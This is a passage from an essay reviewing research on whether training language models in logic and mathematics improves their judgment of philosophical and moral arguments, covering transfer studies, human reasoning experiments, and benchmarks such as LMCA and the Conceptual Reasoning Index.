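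Skills in mathematics and coding supported each other. Models trained on either or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in coding, but lost 0.3 points on a group of tests covering law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. Because these models differed in many ways, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, one on mathematics, one on coding and one on questions from other subjects. The mathematics and coding copies both got worse at the group of tests that included law, finance and medicine.

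None of this training used logic puzzles, though mathematics is at least as close to deduction as anything else in the study. A more serious limitation is that a medical test depends heavily on medical knowledge, which training in mathematics cannot provide. A test of philosophical arguments might depend less on specialized facts and leave more room for improvement.

The result also depends on the model. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested over 20 reasoning models that were strong in mathematics and found that the gains carried over to other tasks in only some of them. In the 2026 experiments on strategies, training on the same mathematics problems changed the scores of a Qwen model and a Google Gemma model in opposite directions on many other tasks. A single experiment with one model therefore cannot settle premise 4b.

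Carry-over to other subjects may not improve with model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more on their training subjects without a matching gain elsewhere, and the six-subject study found a similar pattern at 7 and 32 billion parameters. But the strongest current models are probably far larger than any of these, and they are trained on many subjects at once.

### Training on moral argument

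*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) trained a model on material much closer to philosophy, to test whether rewarding good moral arguments would produce better moral judgments. The experiment used 156 dilemmas from four classic works, including *Les Misérables*, and a solver confirmed that the two duties in each could not both be fulfilled. A small Gemma model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned moral theory, such as utilitarianism. It then compared the arguments in pairs, and training made it more likely to write the kind that won.

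The trained model became more decisive. It used "must" and "should" much more often, and its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas depended less on which option came first. But other measures of judgment did not improve:

| Measure | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 |
| Advice is indirect or hedged | 25.5 | 6.2 |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3 | 44.0 |
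| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 |

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the easiest premise, the one in the user's question. This fits the earlier point that logic does not determine which premises to use, although the model in this experiment was not being trained in logic. The solver checked only that each dilemma was a real conflict, and the reward came from the model's own assessment of its arguments. The experiment therefore does not test whether deductive skill improves judgment, but it shows that one sign of good judgment, giving the same verdict in either order, can improve while other signs stay flat or get worse.

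The evidence also comes from only one small model, with one run of each training version. Matching a fable to its moral is a rather indirect test of moral judgment.

An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, trained a model to decide dilemmas as a particular moral theory would, and the skill carried over to dilemmas the model had not seen. The clearest gains were for utilitarianism and for deontology, which judges acts by duties and prohibitions. Applying a given theory to a new case is partly deductive, so the result is encouraging for one component of philosophical skill. But An and Du rewarded the model for following its assigned theory, and did not measure whether it could tell which theory is more plausible.

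### An experiment that would test the premise

None of the experiments above trained a model on logic and then measured its philosophical judgment. In a simple version of such an experiment, researchers would train one copy of each of several openly available models on varied logic puzzles, and give another copy the same amount of practice at an unrelated task with checkable answers, such as finding numbers in tables. Both copies would then rate philosophical arguments that experts had already rated.

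The second copy is essential because the MATH500 results show that practice at almost anything can raise a score. Both copies should learn the rating format beforehand, so that neither gains just by producing readable answers. Repeating each run several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

It would help to sort the arguments by their flaws. Some would have conclusions that don't follow from their premises. Others would be valid but rely on an implausible premise or answer a claim nobody had made. If the puzzle-trained copy improved only on the invalid arguments, only its skill at deduction would have transferred. If premise 4b is true, the copy should improve on the others too.

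A failure of logic training to improve other reasoning would be informative only if the training had clearly improved deduction on types of puzzle it did not include.

### Logic courses and the selection task

Psychologists have studied the same question in people for decades, often with the Wason selection task, a puzzle Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. A typical version uses four cards, each with a shape on one side and a colour on the other. The visible sides show a circle, a triangle, green and red. Participants must decide which cards to turn over to find out whether a given rule about the shapes and colours is true.

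- If a card has a circle on one side, it is green on the other.

The answer is the circle and the red card. A circle with red behind it would break the rule, and so would a red card with a circle behind it. The green card doesn't matter, because the rule allows green cards to have any shape. Only about one person in ten gets abstract versions like this right. Many choose the circle and the green card.

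People do much better when the rule is a familiar social one. Griggs and Cox (1982) asked students to imagine a police officer checking that anyone drinking beer is over 19. About three quarters correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logical form is the same.

Patricia Cheng, Keith Holyoak, Richard Nisbett and Lindsay Oliver (1986) gave selection problems to 53 university students at the start and end of an introductory logic course with about 40 hours of teaching. The course covered "if" sentences and the inferences they allow, which is all the problems require. The students improved by only about 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

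In shorter experiments, the same researchers found that teaching the abstract rule worked much better when they also showed people how to apply it to selection problems. A brief lesson on checking whether someone has met an obligation helped too. The students on the logic course may therefore have known the rule without recognizing that it applied to the cards. That would be a problem for premise 3 as well as premise 4b, since someone who cannot see that a rule applies to four cards may also fail to see that it applies in a page of philosophy.

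Longer study of a related subject can affect reasoning. Attridge and Inglis (2013) followed students in England taking advanced courses in either mathematics or literature. After a year, the mathematics students were better at rejecting invalid inferences from "if" sentences. They were also slightly less willing to accept one valid form, modus tollens (if P then Q; not Q; so not P), the inference that makes the red card relevant. The students chose their own subjects, so the courses may not explain all the difference.

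### Professional philosophers and philosophy students

Professional philosophers have usually studied formal logic and spent years judging arguments. If this training produces good judgment, irrelevant details should at least not change their moral verdicts. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) tested this online by comparing 324 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to other academics and to people without a graduate degree.

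Some of their cases were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In one version, you can save the five by diverting the vehicle towards one person. In another, you can save them by pushing someone into its path. Most people think pushing is worse, but they tend to judge the two cases more alike if they consider pushing first. The order of the cases affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as it affected the other groups'. It also affected which general moral principles they endorsed afterwards.

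Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) repeated the test with several hundred philosophers, giving some of them time to reflect and encouraging them to consider other ways of describing the case. They also tested framing, for example by describing the same outcome as 200 of 600 people saved or as 400 dead. The philosophers were as susceptible to both effects as other academics. Neither time to reflect nor expertise on the issue made a noticeable difference.

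These studies are good evidence that training in logic and philosophy does not remove some basic faults in moral judgment, but they do not show that the training has no benefit. Philosophers might still be much better than other people at noticing when an objection does not address the claim it is meant to refute, an ability neither study measured.

A much larger study, by Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez (2025), had results more favorable to philosophy. It used records of more than half a million American college students. Philosophy students did better than others on tests of verbal and logical reasoning taken near or after the end of college, and on a questionnaire about habits such as looking for evidence and considering other views. They had also been stronger when they started college, but they still did better after Prinzing and Vazquez adjusted for those earlier differences.

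The adjustment cannot rule out every other explanation, because people who choose philosophy may differ in ways that admission tests don't measure. The study also suggests that practice at philosophy improves logical reasoning, whereas premise 4b requires the reverse inference, from skill at logic to good philosophical judgment.

### How far people are a guide to models

The human results give reason to doubt that training in logic automatically improves other reasoning, but models learn very differently from people. The students on the logic course had about 40 hours of teaching. The model that practised Knights and Knaves went through 5,000 puzzles 15 times, with eight attempts at each puzzle every time, for a total of 600,000 attempts. That much practice might produce an improvement that a short course did not produce in people.

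Training in logic affects models and students differently. Several models got worse at subjects outside their training, whereas a semester of logic is unlikely to make someone worse at medicine. A large part of a model's improvement may also come from learning to state its answer properly, which students can usually do from the start. Human studies are therefore a poor guide to the size of an effect in models, and sometimes even to its direction.

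Years of training did not remove order effects in philosophers, but a model that gives the same verdict in either order does not necessarily have unusually good judgment. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues nearly removed the effect without any training, by putting four example answers in the prompt. The original model's verdicts then changed with the order only 2.1% of the time. The same examples also made it accept the user's framing in 29% of cases, up from 5.2%.

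## How well models judge philosophical arguments

Researchers can test line 5 of the argument, that reasoning models judge open philosophical questions well, without using logic scores. Because these questions have no answer key, researchers usually compare the models' judgments with those of human experts.

### Rating critiques by how much damage they do

Cooper and colleagues built their dataset of rated arguments, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), for this purpose. Each item has a text that defends a position, a critique of that text, and expert ratings of the critique. The experts rate critiques because critiques are easier to assess than conclusions, as the example of Bob's objection about infinity suggested. Cooper and colleagues also point out that few big debates in philosophy have been settled, yet both sides often agree on which arguments are important,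 and textbooks mostly teach arguments.

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on several dimensions. *Centrality* is how much the position would weaken if the claims under attack were false, and *strength* is how far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims. Suppose the position is that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would establish Z, so Z is 75% likely. A critique of X alone has a centrality of about 1/3, because the probability of Z would fall from 75% to 50% if X were false. If the critique halves the probability of X, its strength is 0.5. The product of the two scores, 1/6, is the proportion by which the critique should lower a reader's confidence in Z.

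Raters separately score each critique for correctness, clarity, irrelevant material and whether it sticks to a single issue. The overall rating starts from centrality times strength, and raters adjust it up or down for things like insight and errors. Appeals to authority get a strength of 0, as with "most philosophers reject dualism" as a critique of dualism. If a position is ambiguous, raters mainly consider the plausible reading on which the critique does worst.

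The first release, in September 2025, had 951 critiques of 442 positions in areas such as ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind and politics. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of them, and five other people rated smaller shares. Raters did not see who or what had written a critique, but they could often guess.

To measure agreement, four to six people independently rated a sample of 52 critiques. They then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours, and were told not to change a rating just because others disagreed. On an error measure that combines the parts of the rubric, each person's ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion and by 0.06 to 0.07 after it. OpenAI's GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed from the same average by 0.17.

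That comparison makes the humans look slightly better than they are, because each person's own ratings are part of the average. The 209 critiques that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld rated allow a comparison without this problem. Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5's. The two experts therefore agreed with each other noticeably more than GPT-5 agreed with Cooper, though far from perfectly.

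### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One item in the dataset is about whether a moral conclusion can follow from purely factual premises. Many philosophers, following David Hume, think it cannot. The position text offers this argument as a counterexample, reworded here:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

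The argument is valid. According to the text, both premises are factual, since one is that somebody holds certain beliefs and the other is that her beliefs are true.

One critique objects that the first premise contains an "ought". Claude Opus 4 gave this critique an overall rating of 0.9, on the grounds that the premise covertly introduces moral content. The three experts who rated it gave it 0, 0 and 0.05. The word "ought" does appear in the premise, but only as part of what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks morality is an illusion can agree that she believes this, just as an atheist can agree that the Pope believes in God.

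Another critique is of the second premise. For the argument to work, "everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true" has to imply that if she believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it. That is a moral claim, and the person who thinks morality is an illusion would have to reject it. The experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

Both critiques accept that the argument is valid, so checking validity does not help choose between them. However, Opus 4 could have caught its mistake by asking whether the first premise could be true if no moral claim were true. This is a search for a counterexample, a familiar technique in logic. The bad critique also sounds like a standard objection that is often correct, which may be why Opus 4 accepted it.

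Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without thinking very much. Including worked examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures. So part of the problem in 2025 was that models did not use abilities they had, which fits Carlsmith's distinction between capability and disposition. Wang, Li and colleagues also warn, in *Can LLMs Really Judge?*, that a model that produces correct answers may still be unable to tell valid reasoning from plausible errors.

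### The first scores beside the logic scores

The main score in the 2025 experiments compares how a model and the expert rank critiques of the same position. If the model puts two critiques in the same order as the expert, the error is zero. If it reverses them, the error is the difference between the expert's two ratings, which is 0.8 for critiques rated 0.9 and 0.1 but only 0.02 for critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43. A tie counts as half the error of a reversal.

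GPT-5 had an average error of 0.080, the lowest of about forty models, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Random ratings get half the pairs of critiques wrong, so a judge that got every pair wrong would have an error of about 0.346. GPT-5's error was about 23% of that maximum, with pairs weighted by how much they mattered. This is much better than chance, but GPT-5 still often rated the worse of two critiques higher.

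Newer and larger models generally did better than older and smaller ones from the same company. This is evidence for premise 4b, or at least for the idea that general improvements in models also improve their philosophical judgment. It also counts against the claim in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) that models' relative weakness at this kind of reasoning is almost independent of their overall capability.

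But the logic scores given earlier were a poor guide to which models would judge arguments well. OpenAI's o1 solved 81.0% of the ZebraLogic puzzles and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 36.2%. On the philosophical arguments, o1 had an error of 0.122 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an error of 0.103. The margins of error overlap, so Claude may not have been better, but o1 showed no advantage to match its 45-point lead on ZebraLogic. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 87.4% on ZebraLogic, had an error of 0.115.

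GPT-5 Nano is an even clearer example of a model that scores high on logic but ranks philosophical arguments badly. It got every PrOntoQA question right in *Prove What You Can* and scored 96.4% on ProofWriter. Its error in ranking the philosophical arguments was 0.152, with a margin of 0.021, which is barely better than random. It placed around the middle on the other measure, which covers the whole rubric and depends partly on whether a model uses the rating scale as the experts do.

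Two weaknesses in the dataset affect these results. Cooper and colleagues warn that the long critiques they wrote are nearly always strong, while those written by models tend to be weak, so a model could score well by recognizing the style. They also deliberately added critiques on which the best models disagreed, which makes the test harder for those models than a random sample would be.

### Extended thinking made little difference

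Cooper and colleagues also compared ten pairs of identical or closely related models, where only one model in each pair used extended thinking.

| Model | Error without extended thinking | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
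| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.139 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.142 | 0.149 |
| Mistral Medium / Magistral Medium | 0.145 | 0.141 |
| Mistral Small / Magistral Small | 0.165 | 0.150 |

Thinking reduced the error in six pairs, increased it in three and left one unchanged. The average improvement was about 0.001, and the margin of error on each score was about 0.02.

The possible improvement depends on how closely anyone could match the experts. For the sample of 52 critiques, the human raters' initial ratings had ranking errors between 0.007 and 0.024 relative to the final average. If we take 0.02 as roughly the lowest achievable error, extended thinking produced about 1% of the possible improvement on average and about 10% in the best case, the Mistral Small pair. On the logic problems in QMFOL, it produced about 62% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 93% for GPT-5.4.

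This contrast is somewhat exaggerated. The prompt for rating critiques told every model to think step by step, so even the models without extended thinking wrote out some reasoning. The QMFOL results also come from newer models. But a large difference would probably remain after accounting for both.

Cooper and colleagues found the result a little surprising, because they believe longer reasoning can help with these ratings. Their best guess is that developers train extended thinking mainly on subjects with easily checked answers, such as mathematics and coding, and that this training does not generalize to conceptual questions. Dai's view that AI's abilities are skewed predicts this. It fits less well with the evolution analogy, which implies that a general improvement in reasoning should help with both easily checked and conceptual questions.

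Alternatively, the models may have had the relevant ability but thought about the wrong things. For example, a model that accepted the bad critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument might have used its extra thinking to consider the critique's clarity. Better instructions might then have made the extra thinking useful.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since changed their training methods a great deal. The finding may not hold for current reasoning models, and someone would need to repeat the paired comparison with them to find out.

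### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues introduced the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which combines a larger version of LMCA with two other tests. On each part, random guessing scores 0.

| Part | Weight | What it measures | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Agreement with expert ratings of arguments | About 85 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | Consistency of a model's probabilities and preferences | 100 |
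| DTBench | 20% | Accuracy on decision theory questions with correct answers | About 100 |

LMCA now has 1,461 arguments against 560 positions. As Epoch AI explains, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Correlation isn't affected by consistent generosity or harshness, so a model that rated every critique 0.2 too high would get the same score. The ceiling is 85 because even an excellent judge could not reproduce the noise in the experts' ratings. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

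As of August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest LMCA score, at 73.6 ± 2.1. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024 and showed no sign of levelling off. If that trend has continued, newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra probably score higher. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA would begin to saturate about a year later. The trend is evidence against the view that models will always be bad at judging arguments.

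The overall score hides an important difference between its three parts. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, which is about the ceiling, but the best scores on LMCA and ACCoRD were still well below theirs. If Opus 5 did about as well as Fable 5 on DTBench, it averaged about 68 on the other two parts, with LMCA weighted three times as heavily as ACCoRD, against a ceiling of about 89.

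#### Decision theory with and without correct answers

DTBench is useful here because it includes both checkable and open questions about one subject. Its questions concern situations like Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A very reliable predictor has placed two boxes in front of you. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque. It contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. You can take just the opaque box or both.

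Under evidential decision theory, you choose the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000, so you take one box. Under causal decision theory, you consider only what your action causes. The contents of the boxes are already fixed, and taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, so you take both.

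A model can work out the correct answer to a question about what either theory recommends. For example, evidential decision theory recommends taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, because the two choices have equal expected payoffs at that accuracy. But philosophers disagree about which theory is right, and so about what you should do.

DTBench has 407 questions with checkable answers and another 130 about a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box. Epoch AI explains that the attitude questions do not count towards the score because they have no objectively correct answers. Instead, the results record how often a model's answers to these questions match the recommendation of evidential decision theory. Fable 5's score of 98% therefore shows that it is excellent at working out what follows from a theory in a strange situation. This is a philosophical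 skill that many people find hard, but the score does not cover judgments about which theory to believe.

#### Consistency between separate answers

ACCoRD tests whether a model's answers to different questions fit together. For instance, one copy of a model might estimate the probability that a moral claim A is true, and another the probability that A and B are both true. The second estimate should never be higher. The dataset has nearly 14,000 such constraints, and the index uses the 567 that Cooper and colleagues checked themselves.

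A near-ceiling score on logic tests does not guarantee near-perfect performance here. The rule behind this example is very simple, and any of the best models could surely state it. But each copy sees only its own question, so the model's opinions have to be stable enough to follow the rule without anyone pointing out the connection. ProofGrid found a similar problem, in which models used inferences in their own proofs that they rejected when asked about them separately.

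Low consistency is a good reason to distrust a model's opinions on a topic, since at least some of them must be wrong, but high consistency is a much weaker reason to trust them. The two people in the earlier table disagreed about the mere addition paradox, yet both had consistent probabilities, and a model with either person's opinions could get a perfect ACCoRD score.

#### What the order of saturation shows

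The index results support the conclusion that more capable models are better at judging philosophical arguments. They also support what people sometimes present as a rival conclusion, that these models get good at the checkable parts of philosophy first.

The second conclusion needs some caution, because how soon a test saturates depends on how hard its designers made it. Harder decision theory questions would have lowered Fable 5's score, and easier arguments would have raised all scores on LMCA. But the pattern is what we would expect if training on checkable answers helped most with checkable questions, and the 2025 results on extended thinking also support this explanation.

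Comparisons within companies also suggest that skill at judging arguments is partly distinct from general capability. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other benchmarks, but none was its company's best on the index. Some of these gaps may be noise, but they still suggest that someone choosing a model for philosophical discussion should check its philosophy scores.

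### Tests of moral reasoning

LMCA covers many subjects, but the people who most want to rely on AI judgment are often thinking about ethics. *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025) tests models on 1,000 moral scenarios. It grades their reasoning rather than their verdicts, using more than 23,000 criteria for what experts think good reasoning should include or avoid. Scores on mathematics, coding and science benchmarks did not predict how well models did on this test.

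This is direct evidence against inferring moral reasoning ability from success on checkable tasks, although mathematics is only a rough stand-in for logic puzzles. A checklist is also a limited measure of judgment, because it can more easily record whether a response mentioned a promise to a friend than whether the response gave that promise the right weight.

*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to premise 3. Its arguments came from three articles in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Models saw either an argument's premises or its conclusion and had to supply the other. In most versions, they also saw the passage the argument came from.

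One of the arguments is about an imaginary machine that would give you a lifetime of pleasure while cutting you off from reality. If pleasure were all that mattered, refusing to plug in would be irrational. But refusing isn't irrational, because friendship, knowledge and achievement are valuable in themselves. The conclusion is that pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value.

The scores looked poor. Twelve models got between 0.39 and 0.51 on a measure called F1, which has a maximum of 1. DeepSeek-R1, which did well on several of the logic tests described earlier, came last. However, F1 combines precision P, the share of a model's answers that match the official ones, and recall R, the share of the official answers that the model found:

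F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that lists four conclusions, one of which is the official one, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.25, so it scores 0.4. The other three might also follow from the premises, and the prompt asked for all the conclusions that the premises support. In the machine example, a model could reasonably add that friendship has intrinsic value. Logic alone does not determine which of an argument's many consequences the author cares about.

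The grading could also give a model 0 for splitting the official answer into two claims, such as that deception is wrong and that breaking promises is wrong. Kierans and colleagues found no sign that models were refusing to engage with the arguments, so they tried changing the instructions.

Claude Opus 4.5's score on recovering premises rose from 0.51 to 0.66 when the instructions said how many premises to give, and three other models improved by similar amounts. Applying one improved set of instructions to five models raised their average score on the whole test from 0.51 to 0.58. With the best instructions for each model, all five scored between 0.65 and 0.68, though choosing them after seeing the results exaggerates the improvement. A good part of the models' apparent weakness therefore came from the format.

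It is unclear how much real weakness is left. Kierans and colleagues have not tested human experts, so nobody knows what a good score would be, and their AI grader agreed only moderately with a human one. When models had to supply conclusions, removing the source passage did little harm and often improved their scores. The models probably already knew many of these famous arguments, in which case the test partly measures memory. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can lay out an argument, which a reader can do without knowing whether to accept it.

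### Why a saturated logic test cannot rank judges

Researchers could not use a saturated logic test to measure how logic scores correlate with LMCA scores across many current models. In *Prove What You Can*, four of the five models got every PrOntoQA question right, so their logic scores could not predict any differences in how well they judge philosophical arguments.

Statisticians call this problem *restricted range*. Suppose two abilities have a correlation r across all models, and we look only at a group whose scores on the first ability are less spread out. Let u be the spread within that group divided by the spread among all models. If the relationship is a straight line with the same amount of scatter everywhere, the correlation within the group is:

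r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If r is 0.7 across models in general and the best models' scores are only a fifth as spread out, r′ is about 0.19. The correlation is then strong overall but weak among the best models, which are the ones people want to choose between.

Top models' logic scores are so close together that this is also a reason not to conclude that a weak correlation among them refutes premise 4b. Deduction and judgment could be closely related, but the logic test could be too easy to show it.

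Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, shows how little one should learn from a pass on such a test. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a certain model is a good judge of philosophical arguments. A good judge has a 99% chance of getting a near-ceiling logic score, but a poor judge has a 90% chance of getting one too. If the model gets a near-ceiling score, then:

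P(good judge | high score) = (0.30 × 0.99) / (0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 0.32

The score has raised your confidence from 30% to 32%. If the model had failed the test, your confidence would have fallen to (0.30 × 0.01) / (0.30 × 0.01 + 0.70 × 0.10), or about 4%. A failure would be strong evidence against the model, but almost no strong model fails any more.

A harder test could be more useful. If 60% of good judges and 20% of poor ones passed it, a pass would raise your confidence that a model is a good judge from 30% to 56%. This requires good judges to be better at deduction, as premise 4b implies, and the test to be hard enough to show the difference. ProofGrid's harder tasks might have served as such a test for models from 2025. I know of no study that has compared scores on such tasks with ratings of philosophical arguments.

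### Whose judgment the ratings measure

Because LMCA relies on expert ratings, it may measure agreement with one school of thought. Its raters are a small group with overlapping interests in decision theory and AI risk, and one of them did most of the rating. Some of the rubric's rules are also philosophical choices. For example, the rubric gives no credit for appeals to long agreement among thoughtful people, which a conservative might consider a good reason to believe something in ethics.

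Cooper and colleagues offer some evidence that the ratings don't mainly express the raters' own views on the underlying questions. In the sample of 52 critiques, only three large disagreements remained after discussion, and most of the initial ones came from reading a text differently or expecting different amounts of detail. In one case, the raters largely agreed about how strong a critique was, although they disagreed about whether its conclusion was correct. If the ratings mainly expressed the raters' own views, we would expect more of the disagreements to come from those views.

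One of the three remaining disagreements gives the objection some support. A position text claimed that poverty does not reduce people's freedom, because only other people's actions can. The critique compared someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs just after birth. Both live under the same limits, so it seems odd to call only one of them unfree. Three raters gave this critique between 0.70 and 0.78 overall, but Cooper gave it 0.35. The raters understood the example similarly but differed in how compelling they found it. Cooper and colleagues admit that their ratings of such examples depend partly on their own intuitions, and that other raters might have produced different results.

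People's standards can also change as AI improves. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a study by Yibo Meng and colleagues that followed 16 philosophers for three years. As the philosophers became more familiar with AI and more willing to credit it with formal competence, they also drew sharper limits around what they considered genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have changed their standards to keep AI from meeting them, or they may have noticed, as models became better at logic, that logic was not what they had valued most in philosophy. LMCA's written rubric and hidden authorship give it some protection against shifting standards, but not against an assumption that all the raters share.

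The *AI Philosophy Competition* invited essays written mainly by AI, with a deadline of October 31, 2026. Its judges are a more varied group of experts that includes David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Branden Fitelson. The results, due at the end of January, will show how good an essay people can get from an AI, but not how well the AI judges arguments on its own.

Having philosophers from several traditions, such as Kantians, utilitarians and Thomists, rate the same critiques under the same rubric would test the objection directly. If they agreed about as well across traditions as within them, the objection would be much weaker. If they agreed much less across traditions, an LMCA score would still be informative, but mainly to people who share the raters' approach. The results would probably vary by item, since several schools would likely disagree about the person born without legs, while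 few if any would side with Claude Opus 4 about Aunt Dahlia.
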